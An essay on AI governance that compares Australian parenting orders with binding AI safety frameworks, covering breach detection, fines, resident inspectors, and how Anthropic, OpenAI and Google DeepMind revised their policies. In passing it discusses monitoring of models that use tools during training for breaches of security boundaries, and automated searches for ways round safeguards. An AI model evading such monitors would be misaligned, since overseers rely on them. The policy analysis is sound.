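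OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California for a stricter law that would require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, on a more self-interested explanation for the request. He said such rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would struggle to pay for them, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would spare the smallest developers, but not a mid-sized rival that had just crossed $500 million.

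OpenAI also had the usual reason to want its rivals bound. It said it had already spent heavily on stronger safeguards and accepted delays to its research, so a law requiring its competitors to do the same would cost it relatively little.

Australia could bind developers as quickly as California does without accepting every framework as written. Parliament could make each framework binding from the day the company published it, and give the new regulator six months to reject any clause that fell below a legislated minimum. The company would have to follow a rejected clause until it replaced that clause with a stronger one. The regulator would still need experts, but the law could take effect before the regulator had finished hiring them.

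## How breaches are found and punished

A developer may still break a binding framework if nobody is likely to find out, or if the penalty would cost less than keeping the promise. Breaches of parenting orders are easier to detect, because each parent usually notices when the other ignores one. Australian courts can respond with anything from make-up time for a lost weekend to a prison sentence. Yet most parents in the main Australian study did nothing about the breaches they reported, so orders may change conduct less than Karen and John hope.

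### What happens when a parent breaks an order

Parliament rewrote the rules on breaches in an amending Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023). The new rules took effect in May 2024, with the other changes to parenting law that Campbell describes. A parent contravenes an order by intentionally failing to comply with it, or by making no reasonable attempt to comply. If the seven-year-old says on Thursday that she would rather stay with Karen, Karen can't just pass that on. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia expects her to make the children available and positively encourage them to go. Other adults can contravene the order too, for instance if John's new partner deliberately stops him from returning the children.

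The court doesn't monitor families. It can penalise Karen only if somebody applies to it, and John would usually have to try family dispute resolution before applying. He must then prove each breach, and if Karen claims she had a reasonable excuse, she must prove it.

The Act describes two excuses but allows others. If Karen didn't understand the order, the court can excuse her and must explain it to her in plain language. If she reasonably believed she had to break the order to protect someone's health or safety, she is excused, but only for as long as the protection was necessary.

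A sincere fear doesn't excuse a breach unless it is also reasonable. In *Peluso & Karle* (2023), a mother told the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia that she had broken final orders 22 times because she believed the father had committed sexual abuse. The judge found her belief genuine but unreasonable, and ordered a 24-month bond, a formal promise to the court about future behaviour. The case predates the new rules, which also require a reasonable belief.

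The court can make some orders without deciding whether anyone breached the parenting order. It can give John make-up time with the children, which may be longer or shorter than the time he missed. It can also change or suspend the parenting order, or send both parents to a parenting program.

If the court finds a breach with no reasonable excuse, it can require a bond of up to two years, which may include a condition that the parent attends counselling. It can also make that parent reimburse the other for expenses such as a wasted air fare. For these orders, the court need only find that the breach more likely than not happened. To punish the breach itself with a fine or prison, it must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum fine is 60 penalty units, the units in which Commonwealth law sets fines. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026) gives the value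 of a unit as $364 since July 2026, which makes the maximum $21,840.

Section 70NCC of the Act, as reproduced on AustLII, limits a prison sentence to 12 months and lets the court set it to end as soon as the parent complies. Before imprisoning a parent, the court must decide that no other response would be appropriate. It must also consider how any penalty would affect the children. For example, jailing John for three months over missed handovers would cause the children to miss many more.

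A scheme for developers would need a safety excuse too. Suppose an endorsed framework promises two weeks of outside testing before the company changes any safeguard, and its engineers discover that criminals have found a way round one. The company should repair the safeguard immediately and test the repair afterwards. The family law safety excuse would suit this case because it would require the company to prove that it had good reason to act, and to return to its normal procedure once the danger had passed. Family law also excuses people who did not understand the order, but that excuse would suit a developer badly because the company wrote the terms.

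### What parents do about breaches

The most detailed evidence is in *Compliance with and enforcement of family law parenting orders* (2022), which researchers at the Australian Institute of Family Studies wrote for ANROWS, a national research organisation on women's safety. In 2021 they surveyed 470 parents and carers whose orders dated from June 2016 or later. They also read 147 judgments and examined a random sample of 300 court files from Brisbane, Melbourne and Sydney in which someone had applied to the court over a breach.

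In the survey, 88% reported that somebody had broken their orders, and four in five of those considered the breaches serious. Most thought the parent responsible was being vindictive or controlling. Only 8% mentioned a misunderstanding, and 5% an accident.

Two thirds of the parents who reported breaches took no action. Among parents who had not acted on at least one breach, 63% thought it impractical to go back to a lawyer or the court each time, 43% couldn't afford legal action, and 39% feared that the other parent would become violent. Of the parents who did act, 82% said the problem remained unresolved. Those who had applied to the court over a breach were only slightly more likely to report success than those who had talked to the other parent (15% compared with 12%). Many had tried several approaches, so the survey can't separate their effects.

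In the court files, about two thirds of the applications ended when the court dismissed them or the applicant gave up. The court changed the parenting orders in 16% of the files and required a bond in 5%. Fines and prison sentences were even rarer.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk of punishment. For every 100 people in the survey who reported a breach, about 13 had filed a contravention application. If those applications had the same outcomes as the ones in the court files, fewer than one would have led to a bond.

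The survey probably overstates how often Australian parents break orders. People chose whether to take part, those with bad experiences had more reason to, and each gave only their own side. The court files are typical of disputes over breaches, but most families with orders never have such a dispute. The data also predate the current rules, and most predate the court's special list for breach applications, which began in September 2021 and has a target of a first hearing within 14 days.

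ANROWS concluded that the punitive rules had a "negligible deterrent effect". The survey is weak evidence for this, because a parent who returned the children on time for fear of a fine would leave no breach to report. Only 43% of respondents knew that the court could send a parent to prison, which suggests one reason deterrence might fail.

The researchers' argument about procedure is more convincing. Because a breach can lead to prison, the court treats each allegation rather like a criminal charge and insists on strict compliance with its rules, which is hard for a parent without a lawyer. Penalties that the court hardly ever uses therefore make the milder remedies harder to get. An AI regulator should separate remedies from penalties, so that it can order a developer to run a missed test without first proving the breach to the standard required for a large fine.

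### Whether orders work better than plans

ANROWS studied only people with orders, so its survey doesn't show whether Karen and John would follow an order more faithfully than a parenting plan. There doesn't seem to be an Australian study that compares the two.

Even a direct comparison of plans and orders could mislead, because different kinds of families choose each. The Commonwealth of Australia handbook suggests a plan for parents on amicable terms and an order for those who need something enforceable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 friendly couples write plans and 10 have a serious breach, while 100 hostile couples get orders and 40 have a serious breach. Suppose also that 60 of the hostile couples would have had one with plans instead. The orders prevented a third of the breaches among the hostile couples, but a researcher who compared 40% with 10% would conclude that orders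 made breaches more likely.

To avoid this, researchers could recruit parents who already have parenting plans and offer a random half of them free help with consent orders. They could then follow both halves for a couple of years.

Agreement between parents may reduce repeat contravention applications. In the court files, the parents had agreed on all the original orders in 63% of cases with only one application, compared with 50% of cases with several. Parents may be more willing to follow terms they chose themselves, or the parents who keep returning to court may be the ones who find it hardest to agree.

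With developers, the bias would probably be in the opposite direction. If mainly careful companies applied for endorsement, their record would look good even if endorsement had no effect.

### How well developers kept their White House promises

The best evidence on AI developers concerns promises with no legal force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

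The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 scored zero.

The scores are better read as a measure of how much an outsider could confirm, and the companies did poorly on it. The 11 companies that scored zero didn't necessarily leave their models unguarded. The companies had promised to publish reports on what their models could do, but not proof that they were keeping every other commitment. A company with good security might also want to hide the details from thieves, and some signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

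Wang and colleagues also can't tell whether the commitments changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models before release anyway. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, to show what they did about it and whether they would have done it regardless.

The newer grades from Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute don't show whether companies follow their safety frameworks, because a company could earn a high mark for a strict framework and then break it.

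### Who would notice a breach by a developer

John knows immediately if Karen hasn't brought the children to a handover. But if their orders limit each parent to two standard drinks while the children are there, Karen can't easily find out whether John had a third on Saturday night, and she might end up questioning a seven-year-old. Much of a safety framework is similarly hard to check. The public can see that a company has released a model, but not that it skipped a test the week before.

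A regulator could start by requiring incident reports, which take few resources, but a company can report only what it knows. A deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have made OpenAI report the Medicare access sooner, but the access would still have gone unnoticed for two months.

Employees may know about a breach sooner. A law can protect them from dismissal if they speak to the regulator, but they may still fear for their careers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct between 10% and 30% of what it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. If the most a regulator could collect were $1 million, a 30% reward would be only $300,000. An engineer at a leading developer might have shares worth several times that and might not want to risk lowering their price.

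Auditors can compare a framework with the company's internal records, but they may be lenient with a client that can replace them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers arranged for someone else to assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

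This experiment is stronger evidence than the studies of parents or developers, because the factories that got independent auditors were chosen at random. It suggests that better checks can change what companies do as well as what officials know. An AI regulator would find it harder to recheck an auditor's work, though, because smoke is easier to measure than a model's ability to help a criminal.

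### Placing experts inside AI companies

On 12 October 2026 a bipartisan committee of the Australian Parliament proposed a more permanent form of inspection. In a letter to the prime minister, it recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee cited the Medicare access and OpenAI's delay in disclosing it. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

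Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Mandatory reporting would be a smaller change, because the company's own staff would still decide first what counted as an incident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and it limits how long each inspector can stay at the same plant so that they don't get too close to the staff. Resident inspectors can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. The damage had been growing for years while inspectors were based at the plant.

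An expert inside OpenAI might have missed the Medicare access in June, since the company's own staff did. But once the staff found it in August, she could have told the Australian government that week. She could also have looked for breaches that would never appear in an incident report, such as managers cutting a safety test from five days to one.

To do this, she would need to search the company's records and report her findings without its permission. Hundreds of AI agents can produce more text in a day than she could read in a year, so she would also need monitoring software that the company didn't control. If the company paid her salary, she might have the same problem as the auditors in Gujarat.

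Australia also faces the difficulty that the leading developers do most of their research in the United States. If the government made access a condition of training models in Australian data centres, a company could train them elsewhere. It would have more bargaining power if it made access a condition of selling to Australian customers, or joined with other countries to send a single team. The duties the government announced in November include allowing independent evaluation, but the evaluator could be based at the company or only visit occasionally.

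### What a penalty would have to cost

Suppose a developer has promised to run a safety test that would delay its next model by six weeks and cost it $50 million in lost profit. If it skips the test, there is a 50% chance that a regulator will find out and win a $1 million fine. That fine is the maximum for one violation under SB 53, but the other figures are invented.

Suppose a company saves $50 million in delay costs by skipping a safety test, and has a 50% chance of being caught and fined $1 million. The expected fine is $500,000, one hundredth of what the company saves. Better detection wouldn't be enough, because even a company that was certain to pay the fine would come out $49 million ahead. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to be more than $100 million for the expected fine to exceed the savings.

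Managers may also worry about the company's reputation or think they ought to keep a promise. But a small fine can weaken that sense of obligation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. About twice as many parents then came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seemed to have treated the fine as the price of extra child care.

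A legislature could instead link the fine to the company's gain from the breach or to its turnover. Australian competition law can set the maximum at three times the benefit from a breach, and the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The table applies both rules to the invented breach, for a company with annual turnover of $20 billion.

| Fine | Amount | Expected cost at a 50% chance of detection | Expected cost at a 5% chance | Chance at which it equals the $50 million saved |
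|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $1 million | $500,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Three times the gain | $150 million | $75 million | $7.5 million | 33% |
| 3% of turnover | $600 million | $300 million | $30 million | 8% |

The turnover fine works best for this company, but would be too weak for a smaller one. A developer with a turnover of $600 million would pay at most $18 million, so skipping the test would be profitable even if the regulator always found out. The law could therefore allow whichever fine is larger.

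These are also maximum fines, and the family court's record suggests that a maximum may have little effect if judges rarely impose anything close to it. If the regulator usually won $60 million, a tenth of the maximum turnover fine, it would have to detect 83% of breaches to make skipping the test unprofitable.

#### Orders to stop

An order to stop using or selling a model can take away what a developer gained from a breach, much as make-up time gives a parent back a missed weekend. If the developer released its model six weeks early, the regulator could make it withdraw the model for six weeks and run the test. The developer would lose roughly the $50 million it had hoped to save, and the regulator would not have to calculate a fine.

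An AI regulator would need to act quickly. The families in ANROWS's court files had been in litigation for an average of 54 months, and a developer might replace its model many times in that period. The family court can order make-up time before deciding whether anyone broke an order, and the regulator would need a similar power to order a short pause while it investigated.

A pause would also affect customers who had done nothing wrong. A hospital might have started using the model to find flaws in its systems, and the regulator might hesitate to take it away, just as a judge hesitates to imprison a parent whom the children need. If the company had published the model's weights, an order to withdraw it would achieve little because other people would already have copies. Stopping the release would be better, but the regulator could do that only if it learned of the missed test in time, which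 a resident expert would make more likely.

#### Penalties for managers

When a company pays a fine, the money comes from its shareholders, while a manager who skipped a safety test may have earned a bonus for releasing the model on time. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime deals with this problem in banking. A bank must identify the senior people responsible for each part of its business and hold back part of their bonuses for several years, and those people can lose the money if they fail in their duties.

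A developer could similarly name an executive for each binding clause in its framework. The regulator would need to check that this person had the authority to delay a release. Otherwise, the company might give the job to someone junior and blame them later. Prison should probably be reserved for executives who knowingly broke a clause or lied about it, with proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in the family court. Courts have occasionally imprisoned people for breaching a company's own plan, as in Braithwaite's example of the coal company official who went to prison after a fatal roof fall.

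#### Rewards for owning up

Heavy penalties also give a company more reason to hide a breach, and the regulator needs the company's incident reports. American aviation officials generally don't fine a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days. A regulator could offer developers similar leniency for honest mistakes, but it would have to be more careful with deliberate breaches. If it reduced the fine to $20 million for any developer that confessed, the company in the example could skip the test, report itself and still be $30 million better off.

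The regulator could avoid this by ordering the six-week withdrawal in every case and adding the turnover fine only if the company hid the breach. A company that confessed would lose the $50 million it had gained. A company that hid the breach would lose the same $50 million plus a $600 million fine if it was caught, so it would do better to confess if it thought the chance of being caught was above about 8%.

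## How binding terms are changed

Penalizing someone for breaking a commitment makes sense only while the commitment itself still makes sense. Karen and John's younger child, now seven, will outgrow their parenting terms, and a developer may replace its best model several times in a year. Both sets of terms have to change, and it is hard to decide who may change them.

### Three ways to change parenting terms

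Parents can change a parenting plan by agreeing in writing. They can also use a plan to change an existing parenting order, because section 64D of the Family Law Act makes the order subject to any parenting plan the parents make later. Anyone else the order applies to, such as a grandmother who has the children on Wednesdays, must also agree in writing.

Suppose the consent orders start John's time on Thursday afternoon, and his employer moves him to a late shift on Thursdays. He and Karen can sign a plan that starts his time on Friday instead, and no registrar has to read it. The plan overrides only the parts of the orders it contradicts, so the rest of the timetable still binds them both.

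The Friday handover is less secure than the Thursday one was. Family Relationships Online warns that parents may be unable to enforce the parts of an old order that a new plan contradicts, and no court will enforce the plan itself. If Karen later kept the children home on a Friday, John would struggle to have her penalised for missing either day. They would need new consent orders to make the Friday handover binding, which DS Family Law's *Parenting Plans vs Consent Orders* describes as the other option for parents who agree.

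In exceptional circumstances, a court can state in a parenting order that only a further order, not an informal agreement between the parents, may change its terms. The Act's two examples are a child's need for protection from abuse, neglect or family violence, and substantial evidence that one parent is likely to coerce the other into signing a plan.

If Karen refuses to move the handover, John has to ask a court to reopen the orders. In *Rice and Asplund* (1979), the Family Court held that a parent in his position must first show that circumstances have changed enough to justify reopening them. Chief Justice Elizabeth Evatt warned that litigation would otherwise be endless, because "change is an ever present factor in human affairs". Waller, a Brisbane family lawyer, tells practitioners in *S.65DAAA Family Law Act 1975* that a final parenting order "is never final", but also quotes the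 courts' view that repeated litigation tends to harm the children.

Parliament wrote the rule into section 65DAAA in May 2024. If the parties don't all consent, a court may reconsider a final parenting order only if it has considered whether there has been a significant change of circumstances and is satisfied that reconsidering the order is in the child's best interests. Campbell noticed early on that this wording might not match the old case law. Several trial judges took "considered" literally, to mean that a judge had to think about whether circumstances had changed but did not have to find that they had.

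The Full Court rejected that reading in *Radecki & Radecki* in December 2024. Barry Nilsson's *Clarification of the approach to cases involving reconsideration of final parenting orders* (2025) sets out the facts. A judge made final orders in 2015, when the child was two, after hearing that the parents got on well and would probably work out new arrangements once the child started school. They fell out in about September 2022, and the father applied for more time in July 2023. The Full Court held that a judge must first make findings about what has changed. If nothing has changed, "that is the end of the matter". Otherwise, the judge asks whether reopening the orders would be good for the child. The father still won a rehearing, because the trial judge had taken the wrong approach.

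In *Smits v Jansen* (2026), a parent whose application had failed the section 65DAAA test tried to take the case to the High Court of Australia. The court saw no reason to doubt the appeal decision and no question of general principle in the new application. *Radecki* therefore remains the leading authority, although the High Court has not examined its reasoning.

### What the second signature does

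Karen and John can soften a binding order without going to court because both have to sign, and they want different things. John is unlikely to give up a night just to suit Karen's shifts, and Karen is unlikely to give him an extra one just to reduce his child support. A change that both accept therefore probably doesn't serve only one of them. The exception for coercion fits this explanation, because a forced signature doesn't show that a parent accepts the change.

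Requiring both parents to agree to a change protects the children less than it protects each parent. If both parents enjoy a drink, they can agree in writing to remove a limit of two standard drinks, and no official will ask what the children think. Two rival AI developers would be similarly poor at protecting each other's safety frameworks, since both would save money by dropping an expensive test. A useful second signatory has to be someone whom a bad change would harm.

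No developer's safety framework requires an outside party's consent to change its terms. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. The Trust can veto Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers but not a change to the policy. Giving the Trust a veto over policy changes would be an improvement, but it would still leave the decision inside the company's own structure.

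Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by OpenAI's leadership reviews changes to the framework. The group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides, though the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for the separate framework that the company wrote to comply with the law, and presents material updates to two boards "for oversight".

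### What developers have tightened and loosened

From the start of 2025 to early December 2026, Anthropic revised its policy seven times. Google DeepMind issued three new versions of its framework, according to the dates it lists. OpenAI rewrote its framework once, in April 2025, and by August 2026 was preparing to do so again.

Google DeepMind's changes mostly appear to tighten its commitments. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that people could misuse to manipulate others' beliefs on a large scale. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company also began to require a safety case review before large internal rollouts of some models, as well as before public release. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary,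 adds that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it had "sharpened" its critical thresholds to pick out the threats that needed the strictest treatment. This change is harder to classify, because a sharper definition can let more models through.

In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its main security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. It had previously excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers it was guarding against didn't depend much on theft. That may be right, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic first applied the standard to a model eight days later.

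The largest loosening came in February 2026. Anthropic had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The rewritten policy no longer makes that promise unconditionally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It now recommends the stricter safeguards to the whole industry and keeps a shorter set of plans for itself.

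In exchange, Anthropic promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a public roadmap of safety goals. It describes these as "not hard commitments", but it has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards almost three months early, on 6 October 2026, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

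*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the extra information, though most of it still comes from the company. It concluded that honesty about constraints was better than retaining commitments the company would not follow in practice, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. That is a fair assessment of a voluntary policy, but if binding commitments could be changed on the same grounds, every developer would have a reason to announce that it couldn't keep its promises.

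OpenAI's 2025 rewrite tightened some terms and loosened others. The company made AI self-improvement a separate risk category and required a report on the safeguards for each dangerous model. It also stopped tracking persuasion, saying that the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules dealt with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed out that the first version had described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their interests. Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought the risk back, as harmful manipulation, in the framework it wrote for regulators, although it called its approach exploratory. A developer that edits its own list of risks can remove an inconvenient one, and in this case a legal requirement helped to restore it.

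### Clauses tied to what rivals do

OpenAI's 2025 text also lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts disagreed about the revisions, and that some praised OpenAI for publishing them.

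Anthropic's strictest promises depend on its rivals. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match them or delay. Neither promise applies in the most likely case, where the race is close and a competitor is careless, though the company says it would still strongly consider pausing. Google DeepMind was vaguer, saying in the February 2025 version of its framework that adopting it might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols.

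All three companies reasonably point to the limits of acting alone. But each assesses for itself what its rivals are doing, often with poor information, and Anthropic admits that it will frequently have to rely on its best judgement.

Family law has a better way of dealing with somebody else's bad behaviour. If one parent keeps returning the children late, the other must still follow the orders but can ask the court to change them, and has to prove what happened. A developer bound by endorsed terms could likewise apply to the regulator to change them after a rival's release. The two stages in *Radecki* would carry over quite well. The developer would first have to prove that a comparable model was available without comparable safeguards. The regulator would then decide whether weaker safeguards would leave the public better off. Often they wouldn't, because a second unprotected model gives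 criminals another tool.

### Terms that go out of date

Anthropic issued four revisions in the 134 days after its February rewrite, about one every five weeks. A regulator that took six to eight weeks to review each revision, as a family court registrar does, would still be reviewing one when the next arrived. Some of the changes were trivial, but Anthropic twice redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize".

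OpenAI's experience is a stronger warning against fixed terms. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached "Critical", the most dangerous level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that a model called Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later it was still planning the update, as it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

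By then OpenAI's practice had moved well beyond the old text. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused much of its research computing and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models used tools. Staff are expected to stop the activity if the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. An order made in April 2025 would have contained none of these measures. In late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

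Developers should not be free to edit their own terms. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026). The company was honest about the lapse and had a respectable reason for the change, since frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, but a company that can double a deadline after missing it is not very tightly bound.

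*Radecki* shows that parents face the same dilemma, though it develops more slowly. Orders written for a two-year-old were still in force when the child was ten, and the parents could no longer agree on new ones.

### Expiry dates, notice and emergencies

A regulator could give each set of terms an expiry date. This would force both sides to review them, but the date may fall at the wrong time. If OpenAI's framework had expired after a year, the review would have come in April 2026, about four months before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. An expiry triggered by an event would work better. OpenAI expected to update the framework before reaching the Critical level, and a regulator could make that a condition. The company could then not continue training a model likely to reach that level until the regulator had approved new terms. Strict default rules could apply once the terms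 expired, so that a company would gain nothing by waiting.

The lightest option is to require a company to give notice of a change and its reasons. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, whereas SB 53 gives a company 30 days after a material change. Publication can lead a company to clarify its terms. After the February rewrite, readers pointed out that Anthropic's threshold for automated research could mean either that AI had doubled the pace of progress or that it had doubled researchers' productivity. Five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

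The example also shows that a company can give notice of a change without having to answer objections to it. Researchers could become twice as productive well before progress doubled, as Anthropic notes, so the clarified threshold is harder to reach. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but someone who had relied on the other reading would call it a loosening. The 28 days' notice suggested for new terms would help a little here too, if the company had to respond to objections.

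A safety excuse would protect a company that switched off a monitoring system because it was leaking customers' data, but if the system had to stay off, the terms would need changing too. The regulator could allow an emergency change if the company reported it within a day, and could make the change lapse after two weeks unless an official confirmed it. The emergency would have to be a danger to people, so a rival's product launch wouldn't count.

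### Free tightening and approved loosening

The most promising rule lets a developer strengthen its terms at any time but requires a regulator's approval to weaken them. Under this rule, OpenAI could have introduced its new monitoring immediately, but Anthropic would have had to submit its February rewrite for approval. The regulator would serve as the second signatory that voluntary commitments lack, and would have to review only the changes that might harm the public.

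The rule may make a company hesitate to adopt a stricter term that it can't easily undo, especially if it isn't sure the new safeguard will work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and few managers would want to make that expense binding after a month's trial. The regulator could let a company tighten a term temporarily, so that the stricter level binds for, say, six months and the term then returns to the endorsed level. A company can also exceed its terms without amending them if the regulator wrote them as minimums.

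A harder problem arises when a developer replaces one safeguard with another. Suppose an endorsed framework requires identity checks on every customer, and the developer wants to monitor how customers use the model instead. Suppose also that 1,000 amateurs and 10 professional criminals try to misuse the model each year.

| | Identity checks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs who get through | 50 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
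| Professionals who get through | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total who get through | 56 | 202 |
| Damage, if a professional does 100 times as much as an amateur | 650 units | 400 units |

Identity checks stop more people than monitoring does, but monitoring prevents more damage. The damage comparison reverses at the point where a professional does 37.5 times as much damage as an amateur, and nobody is likely to know that ratio precisely. The company's lawyers could honestly call the change a tightening while its critics call it a loosening just as honestly.

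The rule therefore needs a default, and the safest is to treat the removal of any safeguard as a loosening, whatever the developer adds in its place. The developer could start monitoring today but would have to keep the identity checks until the regulator agreed to drop them. Running both for a few weeks would cost money and put honest customers through two sets of checks. That seems reasonable, since the developer bears the delay and chose when to make the change.

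A regulator could shorten the wait by approving some replacements in advance. The American Food and Drug Administration does something like this for medical devices that use AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) calls the arrangement a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer replace a safeguard without applying if the new one performed at least as well as the old one against every type of attacker in an agreed test. Monitoring would fail that test because it lets more amateurs through, so the company would have to apply in the ordinary way and argue that stopping professionals matters more.

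Some safeguards can't be compared on a single scale. In 2025 OpenAI gave less priority to safety drills, which rehearse how staff would respond to an emergency, and more to continuous attacks on its own safeguards. The company called this approach more durable, and it probably does find more technical flaws. But drills test whether the people on call will stop a valuable training run at night, and OpenAI's new 30-minute rule depends on their doing so. Under the default, OpenAI would have had to ask before giving up the drills. A sensible regulator would probably have let it attack its safeguards as often as it liked but required it to keep one drill a year.

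Occasionally a new safeguard can't run alongside the old one. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now guarantees the unredacted version to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted one. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice that the public version was misleading. Anthropic could not have tried the new rule while keeping the old one, so under the default it would have had to wait for approval. The regulator could reasonably have asked which staff were on the list and whether the managers who wrote the report had chosen them.
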